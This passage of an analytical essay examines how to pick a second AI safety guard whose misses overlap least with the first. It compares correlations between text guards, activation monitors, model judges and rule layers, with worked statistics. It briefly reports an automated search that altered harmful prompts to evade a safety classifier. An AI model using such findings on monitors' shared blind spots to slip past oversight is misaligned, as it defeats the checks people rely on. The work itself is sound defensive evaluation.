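Every pair failed fewer than 1% of the tests, while 10 of the 26 single engines failed between 1% and 10%. This is a far better result for pairing than Karne's, partly because the best engines had few misses left for a partner to cover. The top engine failed about 13 tests, all on a single file (own calculation). Any partner that detected that file on those days would have made a perfect pair with it. Bishop and colleagues count the pairs in each band of failure rates without naming the engines, so their table doesn't show whether the best single engines also made the best partners.

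Many of the engines' misses were also temporary. An engine that recognises files by their signatures misses a new file until its maker writes a signature for it, and two makers rarely take the same time. Some engines also stopped detecting files they had previously caught. In one example from Gashi and colleagues, two engines each missed the same file on several days, but both missed it on only one day. A safety guard's misses are likely to last longer, because a guard doesn't normally receive daily updates.

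The decoy computers recorded 1,054 of the 1,599 files only once each. These fall into 81 families of similar files, probably because the malware rewrote itself each time it spread. An engine that recognises one file in a family may recognise many of the others, so the results rest on far fewer than 1,599 independent cases.

*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, a study by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues with a larger dataset, describes evidence on the effectiveness of diversity as rare. The two earlier papers tested only malicious files, so they could not measure how often a pair flags harmless ones, which a buyer of a second guard also needs to know. In those tests, an engine that flagged every file would have formed a perfect pair with any other engine.

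## Can overlap be guessed without measuring it?

Most teams have no pair results for the guards they are considering. They usually know who made each guard and roughly how it works. They may also know what its maker trained it on and how it scores on different types of harm. Whether any of this helps predict overlap depends on why guards miss the same cases.

### Why separately built guards miss the same prompts

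Two guards can share many misses even if their makers have nothing in common, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose that 100 of the 400 unsafe prompts in the invented benchmark are hard, perhaps because their wording hides the harmful purpose. Suppose also that A's and B's misses are unrelated within each group:

| Group | Prompts | A misses | B misses | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
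| Easy | 300 | 15 (5%) | 9 (3%) | 0.45 |
| Hard | 100 | 45 (45%) | 31 (31%) | 13.95 |
| All | 400 | 60 (15%) | 40 (10%) | 14.4 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts 6 joint misses. The true figure is more than twice that, and phi is 0.20 rather than 0, only because both guards have higher miss rates on the same 100 prompts.

The general rule needs a miss probability for each prompt. Let q_A be the share of all the guards that A's maker could have built, with different training runs and choices, that would miss a given prompt, and define q_B in the same way. If the guards are independent on each prompt, the chance that both miss it is q_A × q_B. Averaging over prompts gives

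joint miss rate = average of (q_A × q_B) = a × b + Cov(q_A, q_B),

where the covariance runs over prompts. It is positive if the prompts that are hard for one guard tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example it is 0.021, or 8.4 prompts in 400. Yang credits the argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make independently developed programs fail together.

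Real guards find the same things hard. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on a benchmark of over 100,000 items. One part covers three categories of risk in medical education. Three guards flagged none of the unsafe items in that part, and the other 16 all had their lowest recall on the same one of the three categories.

Differences in prompt difficulty are also a reason to expect more overlap among better guards. If A's maker fixed all 15 of its misses on easy prompts, A would miss 45 prompts instead of 60, but its joint misses with B would fall only from 14.4 to 13.95. Phi would rise from 0.20 to 0.25 (own calculation). Yang saw a similar effect after adding a pack of cloud rules to the rule layer. On the part of the test set where the pack had most of its effect, the rule layer's correlation with each of the four judges rose, because the pack fixed only misses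 that the judges already caught.

Shared training data can make two guards' misses overlap even on requests that aren't inherently difficult. If two makers use the same public dataset and it contains few requests for forged legal filings, for example, both guards may miss requests that a guard trained on other data would catch easily. This effect is hard to isolate because guards that share data often share a base model too, and makers don't always publish what they trained on.

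Wrong labels create overlap that isn't real. Suppose that 8 of the 400 prompts labelled unsafe are actually harmless and neither guard flags them. The benchmark counts these as 8 joint misses. If the guards' other misses are unrelated, they share about 4 more, so mislabelling 2% of the prompts doubles the joint misses from 6 to 12 (own calculation). A candidate can remove those 8 false misses only by flagging harmless text. Zaratiana and colleagues found the opposite label error when they inspected their guard's mistakes. Some prompts that benchmarks labelled safe asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning, and several good guards would probably share those "false alarms".

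### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

If difficulty explained all the overlap, a team would gain little from looking for an unusual second guard, except one for which different prompts are hard. But how much difficulty explains depends on how finely one measures it. In the invented example, A and B share 30 misses, 24 more than the 6 expected. The split into easy and hard accounts for 8.4 of those 24, or 35%. If 25 of the hard prompts are so hard that both guards miss all of them, putting those 25 in a third group raises the share to 88% (own calculation), even though the guards' verdicts haven't changed.

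Yang ran into this problem with real data. For each pair of model judges, he scored an action's difficulty by the share of other checks that missed it. When those checks were the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 61.8% of the excess joint misses if reviews count as misses, and 53.9% if they count as catches. When he added the rule layer, the figures fell to 48.1% and 31.8%, because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. He concludes that the data can't determine how much of the excess is due to difficulty, and that the remainder isn't evidence of a shared flaw in the judges.

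He also tested whether two judges might share a weakness to disguised commands. Disguised commands fooled both judges less often than undisguised ones did, although the test of encoded and indirect commands rests on at most three joint misses. Similarly, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explains much of the overlap between layered safeguards, and that the rest can't be traced to particular combinations of mechanisms.

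### A guard from a different company

Companies share public datasets, copy each other's methods and sometimes build on each other's models, so a different name on the product may not mean much. The largest body of evidence concerns general language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards and checked how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

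| | HuggingFace leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Effect of both models being well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

I calculated the last row from their regression, for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, high accuracy raises agreement about six times as much as sharing a company does. Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

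This suggests that the guards at the top of a leaderboard may overlap more than those further down, which would be a problem for a team that picks its second guard from the top. But the measure doesn't carry over directly. A guard has only one way to be wrong about an unsafe prompt, so two guards that both miss it always "agree". The useful measure for a pair is how often both guards are wrong on the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much these two measures can differ. Among 15 models answering legal questions, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote couldn't exploit this and scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An OR rule could exploit it on unsafe prompts, though it would also raise more false alarms, as usual.

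Karne's seven monitors don't fit the pattern that more accurate models overlap more. The most accurate, gpt-oss-safeguard, has the lowest average phi with the other six, at about 0.12. WildGuard, the second most accurate, has the highest average among the four text guards, at about 0.34 (own calculation). The average for gpt-oss-safeguard may be low partly because its verdicts are unstable, since random errors lower a correlation.

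For model judges, Yang compared companies more directly. He converts each pair's joint miss rate into the number of independent checks that would produce it. The figure is 2 if the misses are unrelated and close to 1 if they overlap completely, unless the miss rates are very unequal. With reviews counted as misses, the results are:

| Pair | Equivalent number of independent checks |
|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22 to 1.32 |
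| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| A DeepSeek model and any of the four judges | 1.26 to 1.34 |
| Rule layer and one of the four judges | 1.86 to 2.09 |

The small advantage of pairs that include GPT-5.5 may come from how that model's verdicts were gathered, since nobody recorded the settings or version. The DeepSeek verdicts have full records but cover only two of the three parts of the test set. They show no clear gain from pairing models from different companies. GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek has the lowest value in its row, 1.26.

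### A guard that works differently

The rule layer's figures suggest that mechanism matters far more than company. Correlations point the same way. The first two rows below come from Yang's harmful actions, and the other three are own calculations from Karne's 344 harmful requests:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Median phi | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 6 | 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Rule layer and model judge | 4 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
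| Two text guards | 6 | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.51 |
| Text guard and activation monitor | 12 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.51 |
| Two activation monitors | 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |

The four text guards come from four different organisations, so sharing a developer can't explain why some of their pairs have a phi near zero and others a phi of 0.51. Pairing a text guard with a monitor that reads activations doesn't lower the typical correlation much either. Unlike a list of text patterns, both rely on what a language model has learned about harmful requests, which may be why they differ less than their designs suggest.

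Even for rules and judges, the evidence does not establish that misses are independent. Yang tried to show that their misses were unrelated to within a fixed margin, but the test did not support this. For the rule layer with GPT-5.5, counting reviews as catches, the 90% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.31 to 10, where 1 means the misses are unrelated.

The separation also shrank on the 558 risky commands from a different research team, where every check missed most items. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means unrelated misses, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main test set. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19, but an operator with unfamiliar traffic shouldn't expect a rule layer's misses to be unrelated to a judge's.

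Rules suit harms with a recognisable form, such as a command that deletes a database, but are less promising for requests whose harm depends on their meaning.

### A guard whose ordinary output looks different

Researchers have also tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together rather than separately, which shows how many patterns the texts share. They compared this with how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

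Models whose texts shared fewer patterns also shared fewer errors, but the rank correlation was only −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), too weak to choose between particular pairs. After adjusting for accuracy, difference in meaning alone had no detectable link with shared errors (−0.02). Most guards write little more than a label, so this method of comparing texts would need adapting. A team that can run two guards on 100 open-ended prompts can also run them on 100 unsafe prompts and count how many both miss.

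### Scores by type of harm

Category scores are the only one of these substitutes that puts firm limits on joint misses. The limits for a whole benchmark apply within each category too, and adding them up gives a narrower range. If category c makes up a share w of the unsafe prompts, and the guards miss shares a and b of that category, then

sum of w × max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ sum of w × min(a, b).

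The three medical-education categories in Kang and colleagues' benchmark make a good example. Suppose that a team runs NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive and is considering LLM Guard, which uses GPT-4o. With equal weight on each category, the figures are (own calculation):

| Category | Aegis Defensive misses | LLM Guard misses | Possible joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 19.5% | 0 to 19.5% |
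| 2 | 30.8% | 76.9% | 7.7% to 30.8% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 95.6% | 62.3% to 66.7% |
| Average | 47.3% | 64.0% | 23.3% to 39.0% |

With only the averages, the team would know that the joint miss rate is between 11.3% and 47.3%. The scores by category narrow that range by more than half, mostly because both guards miss so many items in the third category that they must miss many of the same ones.

This can be enough to settle a choice. Granite Guardian 3B misses 18.5% of the unsafe items on average, so its joint miss rate with Aegis Defensive can't exceed 18.5%. LLM Guard's joint miss rate with Aegis Defensive is at least 23.3%, so adding Granite Guardian is certain to catch more of these items. The averages alone could not have shown this, because based on them LLM Guard's joint miss rate could be as low as 11.3%. However, Granite Guardian also flags 24% of the safe items in these categories, compared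 with 4% for LLM Guard.

Category recall can mislead badly if the false-positive rate is missing. WildGuard catches 85.1% of unsafe items in the benchmark's messaging section but only 63.8% in its law section, while Llama Guard 2 catches 36.3% in messaging and 86.6% in law. Llama Guard 2 looks like an ideal partner for legal work only because recall leaves out false positives. Its F1 on law is 62.2, below the 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging every item if half of them were unsafe. Under the same assumption, Llama Guard 2's recall and F1 together imply that it flags roughly 90% of the safe legal items (own calculation).

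Category scores still don't show how much two guards' misses overlap within a category. In the first medical category, Aegis Defensive and LLM Guard could both miss anywhere from none to 19.5% of the items. Every category has easy and hard prompts, so the covariance that raises joint misses across a benchmark can also raise them within a category. Yang found that judges' misses remained correlated after he split his test set into its three parts. Finer categories would narrow the range further, but each would contain fewer prompts, so its recall would be noisier.

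### Drawing up a shortlist

A team without pair results should start with category scores, weighted to match its own traffic, and check the false-positive rate for each category. It can use these to rule out some candidates and add others that have a mediocre overall score but good recall where the first guard is weak. If the harms have a form that rules can detect, the team should also consider at least one candidate that doesn't depend on a language model.

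A guard's maker and training data are mainly useful for spotting close relatives, such as another size or version of the guard already in use. A relative with much better category scores may be a good replacement for the first guard, but it is a doubtful choice to run alongside it. A different maker is too weak a signal to rank the remaining candidates. Yang recommends choosing candidates by mechanism and then measuring the combination.

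## When is ranking by single scores good enough, and when are pair results needed?

Suppose a candidate catches 16 more of the 400 unsafe prompts than the average candidate does, a lead of 4 points of recall. If guard A already catches all 16, the lead adds nothing to the pair. If the lead is due to luck, it will disappear on a fresh set of prompts. The pair's recall rises by the full 4 points only if all 16 are among A's 60 misses. The leaderboard score is the same in each case, and most real leads are probably a mixture of the three.

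### Both errors in one forecast

A team runs guard A, which misses 15% of unsafe prompts, and adds the top scorer among the other guards. The winner's published miss rate is 10%, but its true rate is 13%. Luck of this size is plausible, since it would average 2.5 points among ten equally good guards tested on 400 prompts. The two guards' misses have a phi of 0.4, close to the median for Yang's pairs of model judges. The team's forecast of the joint miss rate depends on which of these facts it knows (own calculation):

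| What the team uses | Joint miss rate | Union recall |
|---|---|---|
| Published miss rates, multiplied | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| True miss rates, multiplied | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Published miss rates with the correct phi | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| True miss rates with the correct phi | 6.8% | 93.2% |

A team that multiplies the published miss rates expects both guards to miss 6 of every 400 unsafe prompts, but both miss 27. Correcting the winner's score for luck (the winner's curse) closes about 0.5 points of this 5.3-percentage-point gap, and allowing for overlap between the guards' misses closes the other 4.8. If the team corrects for overlap first, luck accounts for 1.0 points instead. In either order, correcting leaderboard scores for the winner's curse alone would leave most of the team's error.

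A's 15% may be too low as well. If the team chose A because it led the same benchmark, A's score is also subject to the winner's curse. The second guard's score is suspect even if it only came second. Xu and colleagues show that sorting noisy scores tends to inflate those near the top and deflate those near the bottom. With ten equally good guards, the runner-up's recall would be about 1.6 points too high (own calculation).

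An inflated score for A makes the pair look safer than it is and understates how much a second guard would help. If A truly misses 17%, the joint miss rate in the example rises from 6.8% to 7.3%, and the gain from adding the second guard rises from 8.2 to 9.7 percentage points.

### How much a ranking gains

The same two faults affect the choice between candidates. Let r be a candidate's true conditional recall, the share of A's misses that it would catch in the long run, and let sd(r) be the standard deviation of r across the k candidates. A team that picks at random gets the average r. A team that takes the top candidate on some ranking gets more, by

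expected gain in conditional recall = i × sd(r) × correlation between the ranking score and r,

where i is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, 1.54 for ten candidates. The rule is an own calculation under a normal approximation, and it follows in three steps:

1. On average, the top candidate's ranking score is i standard deviations above the mean.
2. If scores and r are jointly normal, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has an r that is above average by the correlation times sd(r).
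3. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

The correlation depends partly on the reliability of the ranking score, which is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences between candidates. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) defines reliability this way for metrics in online experiments. It is 0 if the measured differences are pure noise and 1 if there is no measurement error. In the earlier notation, reliability is t² / (t² + s²), where s includes only the noise that the candidates don't share.

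If the team ranks candidates by measured conditional recall, the correlation is the square root of that measurement's reliability. If it ranks them by single scores, the correlation is

rho × √(reliability of the single scores),

where rho is the correlation between the candidates' true single scores and r. A low rho means that the leaderboard measures the wrong skill for this purpose, and a low reliability means that it measures that skill badly.

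Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, derive the same formula for companies that judge a product change by a quick measure because the outcome they care about takes too long to observe. They point out that a large experiment favours the measure most closely aligned with the outcome, while a small one favours the measure with the least noise. For a second guard, conditional recall is perfectly aligned with the outcome but can be measured only on the unsafe prompts that A misses, while a single score is less aligned but uses every unsafe prompt.

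Plant breeders face this choice when they select on one trait to improve another. *Waterlogging Tolerance at Germination in Field Pea* gives the efficiency of this indirect selection relative to selecting on the desired trait itself. It equals the genetic correlation between the traits times the square root of the ratio of their heritabilities. Heritability here corresponds to reliability.

### Ten candidates

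Suppose that there are ten candidates and that sd(r) is 10 points. This is a realistic spread. With Karne's monitors at their own 1% thresholds, the candidates' conditional recall has a standard deviation of 8 points if gpt-oss-safeguard is the first guard and 13 points if WildGuard is (own calculation). A perfect ranking would gain 15.4 points. Imperfect rankings gain less (own calculation, with an average conditional recall of 50%):

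| Candidates ranked by | Reliability | Expected gain in conditional recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores, rho 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 points |
| Single scores, rho 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.4 points |
| Single scores, rho 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.8 points |
| Single scores, rho 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.1 points |
| Pair results on 10 of A's misses | 0.29 | 8.3 points |
| Pair results on 60 of A's misses | 0.71 | 13.0 points |
| Pair results on 240 of A's misses | 0.91 | 14.7 points |

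With a rho of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5, a second guard chosen by single scores catches about 2 more of A's 60 misses than one chosen at random. A guard chosen by pair results catches about 8 more than one chosen at random. In union recall, these gains are 0.5 and 2 points. When rho and reliability are both 0.9, the two methods are about equal, so the team can skip measuring pairs.

Adding prompts to a leaderboard doesn't help much if rho is low. When rho is 0.3, raising the reliability of the single scores from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 1.1 points to the gain and takes nine times as many unsafe prompts. GuardBench's top five average scores already have a reliability of about 0.98 if the only noise comes from the choice of items (own calculation), so a team that uses it to pick a second guard should worry mainly about rho.

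The table somewhat overstates the gain from pair results, because it accounts only for chance variation in which 60 prompts A missed. If conditional recall also shifts between the benchmark and the team's own traffic, with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability falls to 0.42 and the gain falls to 9.9 points, which is still three times the gain in the first row. The chosen candidate's measured conditional recall will also be too high on average, but this doesn't affect the comparison of gains.

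The normal approximation seems adequate here. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a similar model on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best. With 16 test items, the best rewrite's true advantage over its rivals was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across test sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal model predicted this percentage with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It overestimated the percentage where a few rewrites were disastrous, because these outliers increase the spread without helping to separate the good rewrites. A pool of guards that contains one very weak member could cause the same problem.

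The formula gives the gain over an average candidate, but an average candidate may not be worth adding. In most of Karne's OR pairs, for example, the second guard was not worth adding under a shared 1% limit on false alarms.

### What rho is likely to be

A candidate's overall recall gives A's misses a weight of only a, A's miss rate. If candidates' skill on A's misses is unrelated to their skill on A's catches, then

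rho = a × sd(r) / standard deviation of the candidates' true recall.

If a is 15%, sd(r) is 10 points and true recall has a standard deviation of 5 points, rho is 0.3, as in the first row of the table. If A missed only 5%, rho would be 0.1. A reliability of 0.5 means that the noise in the single scores also has a standard deviation of 5 points. Sampling 400 prompts would produce far less noise than that, but 5 points is plausible if the benchmark's datasets differ from the team's traffic.

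In practice the two skills are often related, which raises rho. Among Karne's monitors, the correlation between a candidate's own recall and its conditional recall is 0.90 when gpt-oss-safeguard is the first guard and between 0.93 and 0.99 for the other six (own calculation). The formula for unrelated skills gives only 0.27 for gpt-oss-safeguard. When the first guard is weak, part of the correlation is automatic. Llama Guard 3 misses 321 of the 344 requests, so a candidate's recall on those misses is almost the same as its recall on the whole set.

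These correlations also depend mostly on a few monitors that are much better or worse than the rest. Qwen3Guard, the attention probe, Latent Guard and the linear probe each miss 245 to 270 requests. Among these four, the correlation is 0.79 if Llama Guard 3 is the first guard, 0.46 if gpt-oss-safeguard is, and −0.48 if WildGuard is (own calculation). Four monitors are too few to make any one of these values reliable, but a high correlation across a whole leaderboard doesn't guarantee a high correlation among monitors with similar scores.

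The correlations are probably also somewhat too high because single scores and conditional recall were measured on the same 344 requests. A monitor that by chance catches a few more of the requests the first guard missed improves on both measures. Provenzano shows how large this effect can be in an archive of 262 online experiments, where the benefit of choosing metrics by a standard method looked more than twice as large when the same customers were used to choose the metrics and to measure the benefit (0.562) as when separate customers were used (0.249). A researcher estimating rho for guards can avoid the problem by measuring single scores on half of the unsafe prompts and conditional recall on the other half.

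Ranking by single scores worked less well for language models that answer questions than it did in Karne's case. Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, chose small groups of models for a multilingual test and counted a question as solved if any member of the group solved it. Choosing the models with the best individual scores worked poorly. It worked better after they removed the five strongest models from the pool, which suggests that the strongest models mostly solved the same questions. These models were not guards, and their groups were not penalised for false alarms, but the selection problem is otherwise the same.

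### Decisions that single scores can settle

In medical research, *Targeted test evaluation* distinguishes a new test that replaces an existing one from an add-on used after it to improve accuracy. The score a guard gets on its own is direct evidence of its value as a replacement and indirect evidence of its value as an add-on.

When choosing a first guard, there is no existing guard to block unsafe prompts, so conditional recall equals recall and rho is 1. Chance still affects the scores, but choosing the guard with the highest score works well if its false-positive rate is acceptable.

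**Replacing the first guard.** Once A is gone, its misses no longer matter, so the team can compare A with the candidate by their individual scores. Berman and colleagues describe a similar situation in business experiments, where a company has already tuned its existing option and most challengers bring no improvement. They warn that correcting the winner's score for luck can add so much noise that the company can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option by enough to justify switching. The team would do better to run A and the winner on fresh prompts, which also removes any luck in A's score.

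**Drawing up a shortlist.** Single scores can remove weak candidates with little work, even if they can't order the rest. Suppose the team ranks the ten candidates by single scores with a rho of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5, then measures pair results on 60 misses for the top three only. The expected gain is about 9 points, compared with 3.3 for single scores alone and 13 for measuring all ten (rough own calculation). Single scores can also cover more candidates. The breeding formula in *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* includes a separate selection intensity, the counterpart of i, for each method. With a hundred guards on a leaderboard, the same weak single scores would gain 5.3 points, not far below the 7.2 from measuring three randomly chosen pairs (own calculation).

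Ranking by single scores is good enough when those scores track conditional recall. They do for Karne's four text guards, whose own scores put possible partners in the right order whichever guard comes first. But somebody has to measure pairs to establish this, and a team that has pair results for its own candidates no longer needs rho. The useful evidence is therefore published pair results for similar guards on similar prompts. An estimate of rho from only a few guards is imprecise. With ten candidates and a rho of 0.3, its standard error is about 0.3.

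### Decisions that need pair results

**Candidates with close scores.** When several candidates score within a point or two of one another, their order is unreliable, and the leaderboard gives little reason to prefer any of them. Their conditional recall can still differ a lot, as it does for B and C in the invented example.

**Candidates related to the first guard.** A newer version of A may score very well for the same reasons as A, and so may miss many of the same prompts. If a candidate misses 13% of unsafe prompts and has a phi of 0.8 with A, it catches only 23% of A's misses, compared with 55% at a phi of 0.4 (own calculation). Shared training data is a weaker warning sign. Karne trained both his probes on WildGuard's data, yet their misses correlate slightly more with Qwen3Guard's than with WildGuard's. For the attention probe, phi is 0.51 with Qwen3Guard and 0.39 with WildGuard (own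 calculation). Shared data is therefore a reason to measure a pair before buying, but not to rule it out.

**Claims about the pair itself** need pair results. Two separate scores can't support a vendor's or safety team's promise of a miss rate for two guards together. The team in the opening forecast would have promised 1.5%, or 6 joint misses in 400 unsafe prompts. Running both guards on that many prompts would have produced about 27 joint misses, with a standard error of 5, which is easily enough to show that the forecast was wrong.

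*Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a guide to reporting studies of diagnostic tests, recommends that researchers state a test's role and the rule for combining it with other tests. If the tests' results are strongly correlated, it suggests reporting the correlation for each pair and discussing whether one test could be dropped. Results for a pair of guards can likewise show that the second guard isn't worth paying for.

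The combination rule matters because it can reverse the effect of overlap. Some operators might use a cheap guard for triage and send only the prompts it flags to A. An unsafe prompt then gets through if either guard misses it. With the true figures from the forecast, this arrangement misses 21% of unsafe prompts, but it would miss 26% if the guards' misses were unrelated (own calculation). Because overlap reduces the miss rate here, the best partner for triage may be the worst one for the OR rule.

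A team that has already chosen its first guard needs results only for pairs that include that guard. Neoh and colleagues reduce the work further by running new candidates only on the tasks that the current group fails. In the example, running the ten candidates on A's 60 misses instead of all 400 unsafe prompts would take 600 runs instead of 4,000. The team would still need to run the candidates on safe prompts to count the added false alarms. Misses are harder to collect when the first guard is strong. If A missed only 5% of unsafe prompts, the team would need about 1,200 labelled unsafe prompts to find 60 misses.

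## Does choosing the best measured pair bring the winner's curse back?

It does, because a team that measures ten pairs and takes the best one is again picking the highest of several noisy scores. Fewer prompts also decide the winner, because the pairs differ only in how many of guard A's 60 misses the candidate catches. A conditional recall near 50% on those 60 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or 6.5 points, compared with about 1.6 points for a guard's recall on all 400 unsafe prompts.

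Let t be the standard deviation of the candidates' true conditional recall and s the standard error. On average, the winner's measured value lies i × √(t² + s²) above the mean, where i is 1.54 for ten candidates, and a share s² / (t² + s²) of that distance is luck. This gives

expected overstatement = i × s² / √(t² + s²).

When t is 10 points, the winner's measured catch rate is 5.4 points too high. If the average candidate catches half of A's misses, the winner appears to catch 68.3% of them but really catches 62.9% (own calculation). Because A misses 15% of unsafe prompts, the pair's union recall is overstated by about 0.8 points. In 400 unsafe prompts, the team expects both guards to miss 19, but they miss 22. The error would be smaller if the candidates shared some luck from being tested on the same 60 prompts that A missed.

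The team should still choose the pair with the best measured result rather than go back to single scores, but it should promise less than that result. The winner's true 62.9% is well above the 53.3% that a team could expect from the weakest single-score ranking in the previous section. If the same averages apply to guard C, its true conditional recall is probably about 64% rather than the measured 70%, and its 3-point lead over B in union recall shrinks to about 2.1 points (own calculation).

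A team that hasn't settled on a first guard has more pairs to compare. Seven guards make 21 pairs and ten make 45, although chance affects the results of pairs that share a guard in much the same way. Karne's best pair was the best of 21 on the same 344 requests, so its advantage of 8 requests over gpt-oss-safeguard at the same false-positive rate may be partly luck. Karne is releasing the monitors' scores, which would let anyone choose a pair on half of the requests and check it on the rest.

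### Testing B against C

B catches 30 of A's 60 misses and C catches 42. Whether that gap could be luck depends on how many of the same misses both catch, and neither the table for A with B nor the table for A with C contains that number. It could be anything from 12 to 30. Only per-item results for all three guards settle it. Here are two of the possibilities (own calculation):

| A's 60 misses | B and C both catch 24 | B and C both catch 12 |
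|---|---|---|
| Only B catches | 6 | 18 |
| Only C catches | 18 | 30 |
| Neither catches | 12 | 0 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| Mid-p value | 0.015 | 0.085 |

McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which B and C agree, because these say nothing about which guard is better. Call the number of remaining prompts n. If B and C were equally good at catching A's misses, each of these n prompts would be as likely to be caught by B alone as by C alone, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often n tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the real split. If k is the smaller of the two counts, then

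exact p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. If the counts are equal, p is 1. When B and C share 24 catches, n is 24 and k is 6, and fair coins would give a split this uneven about 2% of the time. When they share 12, n is 48 and k is 18. C's lead is still 12 prompts, but a lead of 12 is less surprising in 48 tosses than in 24. The exact p-value is below 0.05 only if the two guards share at least 21 catches.

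The team gets the same answer from all 400 unsafe prompts as from A's 60 misses. Under the OR rule, both pairs catch the 340 prompts that A catches, so they can differ only on the 60 it misses.

The exact test is too cautious for samples of this size. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often five versions of the test would report a difference that didn't exist, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of observations. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, from the exact p-value when the two counts differ. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, and it was better at detecting real differences. *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to assess medical AI, also notes that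 statisticians often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

C remains the better guess in both columns even if the p-value is high, and a team that could have either guard at the same price should take C. The test matters more if C costs more or responds more slowly, because the team needs to know whether C's lead is real. The comparison is fair only if both pairs flag the same share of safe prompts.

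### An example with 49 misses

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports a real case with counts this small. An automated search altered 100 harmful prompts to get them past one safety classifier, which scored 49 of the altered prompts as safe. Leong then tested three other classifiers on those 49, counting a prompt as detected if a classifier's score differed enough from the first classifier's score.

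The best of the three added classifiers detected 46 of the 49 inputs. The best two together detected 48, and adding the third didn't increase that number. The pair includes the best single classifier, so it could not have done worse. It detected two more inputs, a difference with an exact p-value of 0.5 (own calculation). The pair's 98% detection rate has a 95% interval from 89.3% to 99.6%, which doesn't account for Leong picking the best pair after seeing the results.

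The thresholds were also the same for single classifiers and pairs, so the pair probably raises more false alarms. Leong therefore calls the gain an upper bound. Stricter thresholds could easily remove a lead of two.

Even so, 49 misses are enough to separate candidates that differ a lot. The two classifiers in the best pair detected 46 and 37 inputs individually, and 48 together. Both therefore detected the same 35 inputs, while only the first detected another 11 and only the second detected another 2. The exact p-value for that difference is 0.02 (own calculation).

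### How many misses a team needs

Fagerland and colleagues print the number of pairs needed for several levels of power (the chance of detecting a real difference), but they warn readers not to plan studies with it, since power depends heavily on the circumstances. A team can do its own calculation. Let d be the true difference in conditional recall between two candidates, and u the share of A's misses that exactly one of them catches. For an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the number of A's misses should be about

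(1.96 × √u + 0.84 × √(u − d²))² / d².

The results for several cases are (own calculation):

| Difference, d | Caught by exactly one, u | A's misses needed | Unsafe prompts if A misses 15% | Unsafe prompts if A misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40% | 77 | 510 | 1,540 |
| 20 points | 80% | 155 | 1,030 | 3,100 |
| 10 points | 40% | 312 | 2,080 | 6,240 |
| 10 points | 80% | 626 | 4,170 | 12,520 |

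With only 60 misses, the chance of detecting a true 20-point difference is 70% if u is 40% and 41% if u is 80%.

These numbers apply to a team that has to demonstrate a difference. A team that only needs to choose well needs far fewer misses. If B and C catch A's misses independently of each other, the measured gap between them has a standard error of about 9 points on 60 misses. The expected loss from picking the worse guard is then at most about 1.6 points of conditional recall, or one extra joint miss in 400 unsafe prompts (own calculation). For most teams, labelling hundreds more misses to avoid that loss would not be worth it.

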